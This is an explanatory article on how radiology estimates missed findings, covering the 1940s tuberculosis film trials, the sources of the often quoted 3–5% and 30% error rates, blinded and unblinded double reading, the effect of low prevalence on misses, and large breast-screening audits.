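# How radiology measures missed findings: second reads, peer review and review of earlier images

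## What a missed finding is and why quoted miss rates differ

Radiologists are doctors who interpret images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, to find and identify disease. A missed finding is an abnormality that a radiologist did not report but that is visible when someone looks again. Nobody records a miss when it happens because the radiologist is unaware of it. Estimates therefore come from later checks, in which a second expert reads the same images, colleagues score each other's past reports, or experts review a patient's earlier images after disease is found. Radiologists have been counting misses since the 1940s, and the rates they quote range from about 3% to 90%. Much of that variation has little to do with the radiologists' skill.

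### From the image to the signed report

A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, might request a chest X-ray. A radiographer operates the equipment and sends the image to a digital archive. A radiologist opens it, ideally alongside the patient's earlier images, searches it, decides what the shadows mean, then dictates and signs a report. This report is usually all the requesting doctor hears from the radiologist. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) argues that the report is an opinion, reached by weighing the image against the patient's history and circumstances, and that few images are clearly normal or abnormal.

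If a tumour leaves no trace on the image, no reader could have reported it, so this is a limit of the technique rather than a miss. According to *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015), most missed diagnoses in radiology come from the interpretation of the image rather than from such limits. Interpretation can fail because the radiologist doesn't notice the abnormality (a perceptual error) or notices it but misjudges it, for instance by mistaking a tumour for an old scar (a cognitive error). Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and cognitive errors at 20–40%.

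Radiologists can miss an abnormality even when they look at it. Elizabeth Krupinski of Emory University and her colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes and found that they had looked straight at abnormalities, sometimes several times, without being aware of them (*Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America).

In 2014, Kim and Mansfield published a finer breakdown of 1,269 errors from eight years of problem-case conferences at a US Army medical centre. As Brady reproduces their figures, 42% were under-reading, where the report left out a visible abnormality. Another 22% were "satisfaction of search", where the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for more. Faulty reasoning about a finding made up 9%, and in 6% the radiologist had relied on an earlier report and repeated its mistake. Somebody had already caught these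 errors and thought them worth discussing, so the percentages may not hold for errors nobody caught.

A miss, or false negative, is an abnormality that is present on the image but not reported. A report that omits a tumour does not show whether the radiologist overlooked it or saw it and dismissed it, so both count as misses. A tumour that the report describes but calls a scar is not a miss under this definition, though the patient may fare no better. Studies differ in what they count as a miss.

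### Counting misses in 1,000 examinations

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show an abnormality. The prevalence, the share of all cases that are abnormal, is 10%. She reports 70 of the 100 and misses 30, so her sensitivity, the share of abnormal cases that she reports as abnormal, is 70%. Of the 900 normal X-rays she reports 882 as normal. On the other 18 she describes an abnormality that is not there, which makes 18 overcalls, or false positives. Her specificity, the share of normal cases that she reports as normal, is 98%. (Radiologists also speak of "over-reading", which can be wider: *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* uses it for a finding to which the reader gives more clinical weight than it deserves.)

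What is her miss rate? The 30 misses are 3% of all the examinations she read and 30% of the abnormal ones. Both figures are correct, and they describe the same radiologist on the same day. In general:

misses as a share of all examinations = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

At the same sensitivity, misses would occur on 0.3% of all examinations if only 1% of the X-rays were abnormal, and on 15% if half were. Counting overcalls as errors too adds (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity), which is 1.8% in the original example, for a total of 4.8%.

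In *Reducing risk in the emergency department*, 35 radiographers gave a first opinion on emergency X-rays, and the researchers reviewed 6,290 examinations over twelve months. Sensitivity averaged 71.1%, specificity 98.4% and accuracy 92.0%. On average, then, the radiographers missed 29% of the abnormal examinations and were wrong on 8% of all examinations. A hospital could truthfully report either number. The averages imply that a little under a quarter of the examinations were abnormal.

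All of this assumes that somebody knows which 100 X-rays are abnormal. If a second radiologist sees a nodule where the first saw nothing, that is a discrepancy, which means a difference between two readings of the same image, whichever is right. A discrepancy counts as an error only once a reference standard or an agreed rule has settled the matter, and radiologists disagree about how that should be done. The reference standard is whatever a study treats as the truth, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel of experts, and it caused problems even in the first studies.

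### The tuberculosis films

By the mid-1940s, health services in many countries were X-raying large populations to find tuberculosis, mostly on miniature films, which were cheaper than full-sized ones. According to *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), the US Veterans Administration set out to learn which technique worked best but ended up testing the people who read the films.

Yerushalmy (1947), the statistician on the project, explained the design in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*. About 1,200 people, the entire population of one Veterans Administration institution, went through four X-ray machines in succession. The machines produced a 35-millimetre miniature, a larger stereoscopic miniature, a full-sized image on paper and a full-sized celluloid film, which was the accepted standard. After several meetings to agree on their terms, five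 radiologists and chest specialists read every set independently. They read the celluloid films again two to three months after finishing.

From the same 1,256 celluloid films, one reader picked out 56 people as showing signs of tuberculosis and another picked out 100. Yerushalmy also showed that a reader's inconsistency can be mistaken for a defect in the film. A reader he called N marked 59 people as positive on celluloid but missed 24% to 30% of them on the other three techniques, which makes the cheaper films look poor. Most of that apparent defect came from N's own inconsistency, since on his first reading of the celluloid films he had missed 22% of the people he called positive on his second.

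Comparing the techniques properly required knowing who really had signs of tuberculosis, and the only way to find that out was to use one of the techniques. Yerushalmy called this a vicious circle. To get around it, he pooled all 20 readings of each person (five readers, four techniques) and counted as positive anyone with at least 11 positive readings. There were 62 such people, so each technique could produce at most 310 correct positive readings. The three cheaper techniques produced 259 each and the celluloid film 250. The techniques therefore found cases about equally well, while the readers differed by almost a factor of two in how many people they flagged.

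Yerushalmy admitted that the cut-off of 11 positive readings was arbitrary. It did not affect his comparison of the four film techniques, which did about equally well wherever he put it. But the same readings give very different miss rates depending on which cases are included. In 21 of the 62 people, the signs were so obvious that all 20 readings were positive. For the other 41, he estimated the average chance of a miss at 27.6%. Across all 62, his table works out to a miss rate of 17%. Lowering the cut-off to six positive readings adds 29 doubtful cases and raises the rate to 32%.

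The results were poorly received. The editors of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which had published the main report, called them "astonishing". Francis Weber, who headed the federal tuberculosis control programme, wrote an editorial to accompany Yerushalmy's article, *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques* (1947), in which he mentioned a "dissent not unrelated to apprehension". He tried to reassure readers that the lesions in the trial were subtle and that other fields made similar mistakes but could not measure them. The second point still holds. Anyone can reread an X-ray film years later, which is not possible with a physical examination. Lysen argues that radiology became known for its errors for this reason, not because it made more of them.

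Leo Henry Garland, a radiologist in San Francisco, published a follow-up report in 1949 and continued studying the subject for a decade. His best-known result is that experienced radiologists missed about 30% of the chest films that showed signs of disease. They also called about 2% of the clear films abnormal, and they contradicted themselves about 20% of the time on a second reading. By his own account, a friend who was a well-known professor of radiology hoped he would stop because the work was bad for morale. Others told him that the figures did not apply to their own everyday practice. Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands immediately repeated the studies and found variability of a similar size, as did many later researchers. As a remedy, Yerushalmy (1949), in *Problems in Radiological Interpretation*, recommended that two competent readers interpret every miniature survey film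 independently.

### Where the 3–5% and the 30% come from

Almost every modern article on the subject quotes two error rates, 3–5% for day-to-day practice and about 30% for retrospective studies. Brady takes both from Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who has published extensively on error. Brady also repeats the popular calculation that a 4% error rate across a billion examinations a year worldwide makes 40 million errors.

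The lower figure comes from three studies, all more than a decade old. University of Texas researchers reviewed interpretations from six community hospitals and found a mean error rate of 4.4%. A trial of Radpeer, a programme in which radiologists score their colleagues' earlier reports, covered more than 20,000 examinations by over 250 radiologists and gave a rate of 3–3.5%. A quality-improvement study of 26 radiologists and 6,703 cases gave 3.48%. The Radpeer trial counted colleagues' disagreements with a report, so its rate excludes any nodule that the reviewer also overlooked.

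The 30% goes back to Garland's chest films, and later studies with roughly similar results have propped it up. "Roughly similar" is generous, though. Brady's own compilation shows how different the ingredients are:

| Published | Images | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Chest X-rays, suspected tuberculosis | Films that different observers interpreted differently | 10–20% |
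| 1981 | Earlier chest X-rays of patients with lung cancer | Lesions visible but not reported | 40% |
| 1983 | Earlier chest X-rays of people whose lung cancer screening had found | Cancers visible in retrospect | 90% |
| 1990, 1994 | Barium enemas (X-rays of the bowel) | Visible lesions that the average observer missed | 30% |
| 1993 | Earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer | Signs of cancer found by reviewers who did not know the outcome, and by reviewers who did | 41% and 75% |
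| 1999 | Chest X-rays of patients with lung cancer | Missed diagnoses | 19% |
| 1999 | Emergency department X-rays | Major disagreements between two observers | 5–9% |

Most of these studies are more than 25 years old, and several concern examinations that CT or endoscopy has since largely replaced. Averaging rows like these would not give a meaningful estimate. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives the range in academic settings as 13% to 90%, depending on the experimental conditions and how the researchers defined an error.

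The usual explanation for the gap between 3–5% and 30%, which Garland himself gave in 1959, is that the first is a share of all films and the second a share of abnormal films. If a reader looks at 100 films, ten of them abnormal, and misses three of the ten and wrongly reports an abnormality on two of the others, the reader is wrong on 5% of the films but has missed 30% of the abnormal ones. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With Garland's own rates, 30% of abnormal films missed and 2% of clear films wrongly called abnormal, the overall error rate is 3–5% only if about 4–11% of examinations are abnormal. That may be realistic for a screening programme. In the emergency radiographers' study, the share was closer to a quarter and the error rate was 8%. If everyday hospital work contains that much disease and reviewers still find errors in only 3–5% of it, then either everyday abnormalities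 are easier to spot than those in the test sets or reviewers are overlooking many misses, and we can't tell which from these two figures.

The miss rate also depends on what counts as an error, even when the denominator is the same. In *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic*, experts rechecked 243 CT reports for lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers. The original report had a wrong or missing follow-up plan in 10% of the scans, but the radiologist had missed a nodule in only four scans (2%). Quoting the 10% as a miss rate would overstate it by a factor of six.

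### Has the rate stayed the same for 75 years?

Showing whether an error rate has changed requires measuring the same quantity each time. In the RSNA article, in a discussion of Garland's 30% figure, Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State University, compares today's field with that of 1949 and says that "the error rate is the same". In Diagnostic Imaging's *Humans are error-prone, but in medicine that can spell disaster*, he again describes an error rate that will not go away, but puts it at "at least 3%". Both statements can be true of the same radiologists, as the 1,000 X-rays show, because the two figures measure different quantities. Comparing them therefore cannot test the common claim that radiology's error rate has not changed since Garland.

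Sources disagree about what Garland's 30% measures. RSNA describes it as the share of abnormal chest X-rays on which radiologists missed something important. *Let us talk about mistakes* describes it as the rate at which readers differed from one another and dates it to 1959. Lysen also presents it as disagreement between readers. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* reports an average error rate of 30% on test images with proven pathology, unchanged since the 1960s. In the 1947 trial, no reader called more than 100 of the 1,256 celluloid films positive, so even if two readers had not agreed on a single positive film, they could have disagreed about tuberculosis on at most 200 films, or 16%. A figure of 30% therefore makes sense only as a share of the positive films, not of all films.

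A 2010 study from Massachusetts General Hospital is often compared with Garland's work. Three experienced abdominal radiologists reread 60 CT scans without seeing the original reports, half of which were their own. Brady gives the rates of major discrepancy as 26% with other radiologists' reports and 32% with their own. We can learn very little from the similarity between these rates and Garland's 30%, because the 2010 study counted discrepancies rather than misses, used a type of examination that did not exist in 1949, and included every scan in the denominator rather than only the abnormal ones.

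The way researchers build test sets is another reason to distrust the apparent constancy of miss rates. They have little reason to include films that everyone reads correctly, like the 21 obvious cases in the 1947 trial, or lesions that nobody can see. The remaining cases are moderately difficult, so they tend to produce moderate miss rates in any decade. Better machines also change which abnormalities are visible and can therefore be missed. A five-millimetre nodule that a CT scan shows clearly would often have left no visible mark on a 1940s chest film, so by definition nobody could have missed it. Radiologists could be missing the same share of visible abnormalities as in 1949 while overlooking far less disease.

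A fair test of whether the miss rate has changed would give radiologists from different periods the same films and use the same reference standard. None of the studies that people cite for an unchanged rate did that. The rate may indeed be unchanged, but the evidence for this is that studies measuring different things produced similar numbers.

There is much better evidence that readers still disagree. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* studied a task close to the original one, with children instead of veterans. It measured how far readers agreed that a chest X-ray suggested tuberculosis, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. Agreement was 0.29 for 218 children in a setting where the disease is common and 0.31 for 674 children where it is rare. It was much higher for some individual signs, such as alveolar opacities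 (0.62 and 0.65), the cloudy patches that appear where the air sacs have filled. For enlarged lymph nodes it was only 0.20 and 0.27.

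## Blinded and unblinded second reads

Yerushalmy wanted a second, independent reader so that survey programmes would miss less tuberculosis. A second reading can also be used to measure misses, because any image on which two readers differ may contain one. The number of such images depends heavily on how the hospital or the researchers organise the reading. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) lists at least half a dozen arrangements called double reading.

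### Ways of reading an image twice

The radiologist in the earlier example read 1,000 chest X-rays, reported 70 of the 100 abnormal ones and described an abnormality on 18 of the 900 normal ones. A colleague of exactly the same ability now does a blinded second read, which means he reads the same films without seeing her reports or knowing what happened to the patients. If we assume, optimistically, that he is no more likely to miss the abnormal films she missed than the other abnormal ones, both will report the same 49 abnormal films, each will report 21 that the other missed, and both will miss nine. Each will also overcall about 18 normal films, rarely the same ones, which brings the total to about 77 discrepancies.

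Comparing the two sets of reports shows 77 discrepancies but not who was right in each. Treating the second reader as correct would give the first reader 39 misses, of which 21 are real and 18 are the second reader's overcalls. The comparison also can't reveal the nine abnormal films that both readers passed as normal, and estimating their number takes further assumptions about how the two readers' mistakes are related.

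In clinical double reading, the second reader normally sees the first report and can correct it before it goes out. This is good for the patient but makes the measurement weaker. Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, suggest that a reader who already knows what a colleague found may stop looking too soon. They quote a meta-analysis of CT studies by Wu and colleagues, in which the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second reader knew the first report and 12.1% when they did not. The 12.1% figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 29.4%), and the blinded and unblinded studies presumably differed in other ways too, so the sixfold ratio does not measure the effect of blinding alone. Still, it is hard to doubt that second readers report more major discrepancies when they don't know the first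 report.

Two radiologists can also read the images together and agree on one report. Their individual opinions aren't recorded separately, so researchers can't calculate a discrepancy rate and can only test whether the joint report is more accurate than a single reader's. Often it is not much more accurate. In a study of 994 barium enemas in Geijer and Geijer's review, joint reading left sensitivity at 76% and lowered specificity from 91% to 86%. In *Detection of lung cancer on the chest radiograph* (Quekel, 2001), joint reading of 100 chest X-rays raised sensitivity from 33% to 37% and left specificity at 92%.

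Screening programmes often keep the two readings separate and treat the case as positive if either reader does. In the example, this rule would pick up 91 of the 100 abnormal films but raise the number of overcalls from 18 to about 36. In Quekel's study, combining two independent readings raised sensitivity from 33% to 46% and lowered specificity from 92% to 87%. If their misses had been unrelated, two readers who each found 33% of the cancers should together have found about 55%. The actual figure of 46% suggests that they tended to miss the same tumours. The example assumes that misses are unrelated, so it probably underestimates the number of films that both readers would miss, which it puts at nine.

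A third reader can settle disagreements. In arbitration, or adjudication, the third reader knows what the dispute is about, looks at the spot in question and decides. In the example, he would have to look at only 77 films, and if his judgement is good, he can tell which discrepancies were misses and which were overcalls. But he knows that one colleague saw something and where, so he isn't reading the film afresh. He also never looks at the films on which both readers made the same mistake.

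In the alternative, which Geijer and Geijer call pseudo-arbitration, a third reader reads the disputed film without knowing that there is a dispute, and the majority reading is accepted. If the third reader had the same ability as the other two, 78 abnormal films would be correctly reported, with about one overcall. This would remove nearly all the overcalls, but it would also miss 13 abnormal films that one of the first two readers had correctly reported. When Hessel and colleagues had eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays in 1978 and combined their readings in various ways, this method worked best overall. It cut errors by 37% and added 19% to the cost of an error-free interpretation.

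The best rule seems to depend on why the readers disagree. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* had two panels of three radiologists each read the same 1,100 chest X-rays, then measured how well the panels' verdicts matched under different rules (1 is again perfect agreement). With fractures, readers mostly disagreed because someone had overlooked a subtle one. Accepting any positive reading gave an agreement of 0.75 between the panels, compared with 0.64 for a majority vote. With airspace opacities (cloudy patches in the lung), readers mostly disagreed about what to call the shadow. The any-positive rule gave 0.43, no better than two individual radiologists (0.44), while a majority vote gave 0.62. These figures measure how repeatable a verdict is, not whether it is correct.

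### From 0.4% to 22%

Geijer and Geijer searched the literature in January 2017 and selected 46 studies, leaving out those that dealt only with mammography, screening or the checking of trainees' reports. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. They did not calculate an average because the studies defined an important discrepancy in such different ways, and they did not grade the studies for quality. Six of the 46 show how little the designs have in common:

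| Study | Images | Second reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan 2006 | 1,081 emergency head CT scans | Brain-imaging specialists reviewed the original reports | 0.4% clinically significant errors |
| Bisset 2014 | 3,865 X-rays of children's limbs | A paediatric radiologist read them blind and another settled differences | 2.7% misses or overcalls |
| Lauritzen 2016 | 1,071 abdominal CT scans that the first reader had picked for a second reading | A colleague reviewed the report | 14% clinically important changes |
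| Eakins 2012 | 773 cases referred to a children's hospital | A paediatric specialist reviewed them | 22% major disagreements |
| Quekel 2001 | 100 chest X-rays, for lung cancer | Independent and blinded | Sensitivity up from 33% to 46% |
| Wormanns 2005 | Chest CT scans of nine patients with 457 nodules | Independent | Sensitivity up from 64% to 79% |

Quekel and Wormanns measured sensitivity, so their results can't be compared directly with discrepancy rates. Wormanns also counted nodules instead of patients, and all 457 nodules came from nine people. An earlier paper by the same group, also on nine patients with 457 nodules, reports sensitivities of 54% for single reading and 67% for double reading. In the 2005 study, a third reader raised the sensitivity to 87%, so the first two readers had both left at least 8% of the nodules unreported, and comparing their reports would not have revealed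 these.

The choice of cases explains much of the spread. Eakins and Bisset both used paediatric specialists as second readers, and Bisset's were blinded, which should raise the rate of disagreement. Yet Eakins found eight times as much. Children referred to a specialist hospital are likely to have something complicated, while many X-rays of a child's sore wrist or ankle are normal. A difference in the prevalence of abnormal films could produce this gap even if the readers were the same. The two imaginary colleagues above disagree on 42% of abnormal films and about 4% of normal ones. They would therefore disagree on about 4% of all films if 1% were abnormal, 8% if 10% were, and 23% if 50% were, which covers most of the range in the review.

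Lauritzen's cases are a more unusual sample, because the first reader chose which scans got a second read. Geijer and Geijer point out that these were probably the more difficult scans, so the 14% would be too high for abdominal CT in general. But a radiologist who has overlooked a tumour has no particular reason to ask for a second opinion. The sample therefore contains many cases where the first reader had doubts but perhaps few plain oversights, which are the misses an audit most needs to find. The same design gave 9% in 1,023 chest CT scans.

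The second reader's specialisation matters too. Bell and Patel looked at 1,303 body CT scans that radiologists without special training in abdominal imaging had reported during evening and night shifts. Core members of the abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the cases they reviewed, while secondary members found them in 2.0%. In Lauritzen's study, abdominal radiologists made important changes more often than others when they read second, and when they read first, their colleagues found less to change.

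Specialists probably do catch findings that others miss, but most of these studies don't establish this, because the specialist's reading was also the reference standard and every disagreement counted against the first radiologist. A few studies have checked the specialists against a later diagnosis. In cases with such a diagnosis, Eakins found the second interpretation more accurate 90% of the time, and Zan and colleagues, who reviewed 4,534 brain and spine scans from other hospitals, found the same 84% of the time. In *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, the second opinion changed the cancer stage of 56% of patients with head and neck cancer, and pathology proved it correct in 93% of those who had surgery. These results favor the specialists, though in about one case in ten their revision was no improvement. Patients who get a biopsy or an operation also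 aren't a random sample of the patients whose scans were reread.

The rate of disagreement also depends on what counts as one. In a study of 512 trauma patients' abdominal CT scans, the second reader disagreed with something in 30% of the reports, but the disagreement changed the patient's care in only 2.3%. In a study of 143 CT scans of cancer patients, the rate of major disagreement was 17%, and treatment changed in 3%. In Robinson's 1999 study of emergency X-rays, major disagreements affected fewer than one film in ten, yet the three radiologists agreed on only 51% of abdominal, 61% of chest and 74% of skeletal films. Jordan's 0.4% counts only discrepancies that changed the patient's management, and including the ten lesser errors would raise it to 1.3%. The 22% at the other end also covers only discrepancies that researchers classed as significant, so counting every discrepancy could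 give a higher rate.

Guérin and colleagues tried to remove some of these problems by making the second reading as ordinary as possible. Over a year at a Montreal hospital, they put 119 outpatient head CT scans back into the next working day's list as though they were new. The eight neuroradiologists (specialists in imaging the brain) knew that a study was going on, but it involved fewer than 1% of their patients, and they could not tell which ones or see the first reports. The researchers expected a discrepancy rate of about 5%.

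Guérin and colleagues found that in 15.1% of the scans, one report left out a clinically relevant finding that the other mentioned, or the two contradicted each other about whether a disease had progressed. In another 9.2%, both reports mentioned the finding but disagreed about its location or severity. Other neuroradiologists who reviewed 1,000 of their own institution's cases had found clinically significant discrepancies in only 2%. Guérin and colleagues think blinding is the main reason for the difference. They also suspect that reviewers who know they are taking part in an audit are charitable and mention only a colleague's worst mistakes. Both explanations are plausible, but part of the gap between 2% and 15% must come from how Guérin's group classified discrepancies. They went by what the reports contained, not by clinical importance, and most of the discrepancies made little difference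 to the patient.

These same readers, however, agreed almost perfectly on whether a scan contained any relevant finding, with a kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance). Two radiologists can easily agree that a scan is abnormal but describe different abnormalities, so a study that records only "normal" or "abnormal" will leave out many important missed findings.

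The radiologist's skill also appears to affect the error rate. In *Interpretation of abdominal CT* (1997), Bechtold and colleagues compared the reports of 694 abdominal CT scans with the view of a consensus panel and found errors in 7.6%, with 2.7% clinically significant. The five radiologists' error rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.1%. They worked in the same department under the same review, so the design can't explain that difference, and the researchers concluded that skill was the main influence on the error rate. Comparing radiologists within one review makes much more sense than comparing the rates of two different reviews.

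Second readers also miss findings. In a French study of 177 trauma patients, a second reader reviewed the whole-body CT scans and found 157 injuries, mostly minor, that the first reports had missed in almost half of the patients. The second reader also missed injuries in 14 patients.

### Radiologists who disagree with themselves

Some of the disagreement between two readers would exist even if the same person did both readings. The radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital had major discrepancies with their own CT reports slightly more often than with other people's. Sixty scans are too few to show that radiologists disagree more with themselves than with others, but the results give no sign that they disagree less. *The limited detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays* reports a similar result for small lung tumours, with a kappa of 0.38 when the same observer read the films twice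 and 0.48 between different observers.

Brady lists a 1997 study by Tudor and colleagues in which five experienced radiologists read the same mix of normal and abnormal X-rays twice, five months apart. Their average accuracy was 77% the first time and 80% the second, but individual readings could have changed in both directions without moving the average much. The radiologists had clinical information about the patients only the second time, so changes between readings could reflect inconsistency, the added information, or both.

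When a radiologist contradicts her own report, a difference in training can't be the cause. So if a specialist rereads a general radiologist's scans and disagrees with 10% of the reports, the general radiologist's lack of expertise doesn't necessarily explain every discrepancy. She might well have disagreed with some of those reports herself if she had reread the scans.

Disagreements between readings give a minimum error rate. If a tumour is reported in one reading and ruled out in another, at least one reading is wrong. The average error rate per reading must therefore be at least half the rate of contradiction, whether the readings came from one radiologist or two. The Massachusetts radiologists had major discrepancies with 32% of their own reports. If these were contradictions and not differences of emphasis, at least 16% of readings contained a serious mistake. Robinson's estimate for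 emergency X-rays is consistent with this, with major disagreement on 5–9% of films and an estimated 3–6% error rate for each reader.

### Rare cancers are easier to miss

Many studies of double reading use collections of images in which a third or a half of the cases are abnormal, because collecting enough cancers from routine work would take too long. Readers may behave differently when they expect to find disease. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

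Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this happens to radiologists at work. They gave fictitious names to 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and slipped them into a large hospital's normal screening list over nine months, slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, and none of them reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours, knowing it was a study.

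The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The images were identical, so invisible tumours can't explain the misses. Overcalls rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance.

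Evans and colleagues think that people who rarely see a target become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target and give up the search sooner. Most of the time this is sensible, because something that looks like a rare event usually isn't one. This caution may not explain all of the extra misses, though. Under the standard statistical model of such decisions, going from 30% to 12% misses just by becoming less cautious would push overcalls from 20% to about 42%, but they rose only to 27%. With 50 normal cases this may be luck, but the radiologists may also have read better in the laboratory, where they had no patients waiting and knew that someone was testing them.

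The design can't rule that out, because prevalence was not the only thing that changed. Evans and colleagues admit this, but say a cleaner experiment is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory study at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients were apparently real. That is reasonable, but a motivated radiologist working through a long list may still have been less attentive.

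*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether people would find more targets in a simulated screening task if added fake targets made them seem more common. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and the ability to tell targets from non-targets did not improve. This suggests that participants had mostly just become less cautious about reporting a target.

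For an audit, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. A radiologist who misses 12% of cancers in a test may miss 30% of the same cancers at work, so a good test result is weak evidence of daily performance. A second reader who knows that many of the images show cancer will probably also report more than he would on a normal day. The first radiologist, who saw the same images scattered among hundreds of normal ones, will look careless by comparison. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could regularly insert known cases into routine work for quality control. This avoids the problem, and the right answers are already known, but they had to create fictitious patient records and a way to stop the reports from becoming official.

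### Half a million mammograms

Double reading has been routine on a large scale for longest in breast screening. Screening programmes follow the women afterwards, so they eventually learn about many of the cancers that both readers missed. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a Dutch programme in which adding a second reader with consensus discussion would raise sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%, with 37 more cancers found and 148 more referrals. Two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of those 37 cancers.

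British programmes check their own performance by tracking the share of cancers that only one reader spotted. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* sets an audit standard of about 10% of all detected cancers, with 5% to 15% acceptable. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reports that in London only one reader spotted 57 of 670 cancers, or 8.5%. The second reader found 69% of those 57. That figure should be close to half if the two roles were interchangeable, so the second readers may have been more experienced or worked under different conditions.

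The largest set of figures comes from *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022), which analysed the mammograms of 487,118 women screened in Norway between 2006 and 2017. Two radiologists independently scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gave a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher, the case went to a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the finding. A third radiologist joined if the two could not agree. The researchers then looked for interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. They also included cancers that appeared more than six months after a recall had ended with an all-clear.

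| Outcome of the two readings | Women | Cancers found at this screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists scored the images as normal | 437,096 | – | 735 |
| At least one flagged them, but the discussion dismissed the finding | 30,242 | – | 117 |
| The discussion led to a recall | 19,780 | 3,024 | 59 |

Of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, both radiologists had flagged 2,327 and only one had flagged the other 697, or 23%. The average radiologist missed half that share, 11.5%, because each cancer had two readings and 697 of the 6,048 readings were negative. This is a minimum, because the 3,024 cancers don't include any that both radiologists missed. The cancers that only one radiologist flagged tended to be smaller than those both flagged (a median of 11 millimetres against 14) and had spread to the lymph nodes less often.

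The Norwegian 23% is almost three times the London figure, but this doesn't show that Norwegian radiologists miss more, because in Norway a "probably benign" from one reader was enough to send a case to discussion. The Royal College also warns that the share depends on what happens after the reads, since a consensus meeting may send too many cancers back to routine screening. A programme could lower its share of single-reader cancers, and so look better in the audit, by dismissing more of the cases that only one reader flagged, but it would then find fewer tumours.

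Some of the suspicions dismissed in discussion may have been right. In 27,008 cases, only one radiologist had flagged the images and the suspicion was dismissed after discussion. Within about two years, 340 of these women (1.3%) were diagnosed with breast cancer, either between screenings or at the next one. Martiniussen and colleagues caution that the cancer was not always at the spot that had aroused suspicion, and might be in the other breast.

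Women with two negative readings had a lower risk of interval cancer, about 1.7 in 1,000, compared with 3.9 in 1,000 among women whose images at least one radiologist had flagged but the discussion had dismissed. But nine in ten women had two negative readings, so that group accounted for 81% of all interval cancers, or 735 women. Comparing the two radiologists' scores could not have identified these women, because the scores were the same. Some of their tumours would have left no visible sign on the mammogram, and both independent readers missed the others.

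## Estimating a miss rate when the second reader also makes mistakes

It may be possible to estimate how many of the second reader's objections are false alarms and how many abnormalities both readers missed, even though the two sets of reports can't identify those abnormalities. Epidemiologists have worked out several ways to do this. All of them need something the reports don't contain, either a measurement of the readers' error rates or an assumption about how their mistakes are related.

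### How far off a raw count can be

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many abnormalities its radiologists missed in 10,000 examinations, of which 500 (5%) are abnormal. The first reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%. She correctly reports 425 of the abnormal examinations, misses 75 and overcalls 95 normal ones, so she reports 9,480 examinations as normal. A second reader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% then reads those 9,480.

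Suppose also that the abnormalities she missed are no harder for him to find than any others. Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same true status (normal or abnormal), a mistake by one reader does not make a mistake by the other more likely. He then finds 67 or 68 of her 75 misses. He also flags 2% of the 9,405 truly normal examinations, adding 188 false alarms. The hospital counts about 256 discrepancies, more than three times the number of misses.

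Even with a specificity of 98%, his false alarms outnumber the real misses, because the first reader has already caught most of the disease and only 0.8% of the examinations left to reread are abnormal. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern in 99,013 Dutch screening mammograms. The second radiologist flagged 612 women whom the first had passed, and 530 of them (87%) turned out not to have cancer. The other 82 did have cancer, but they weren't all of the first radiologist's misses. Mammographers, who take the images, had doubts about some women whom both radiologists had passed, and further checks on 22 of them found six more cancers.

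A hospital can remove the false alarms by sending every discrepancy to an expert panel. If the panel is always right, the count in the example falls from 256 to 67 or 68, close to the true count of 75. But radiologists tend to miss the same abnormalities. If the second reader catches only 40% of what the first missed, the panel confirms 30 of the 75 misses. The hospital would then estimate the first reader's sensitivity at 93%, when it is actually 85%.

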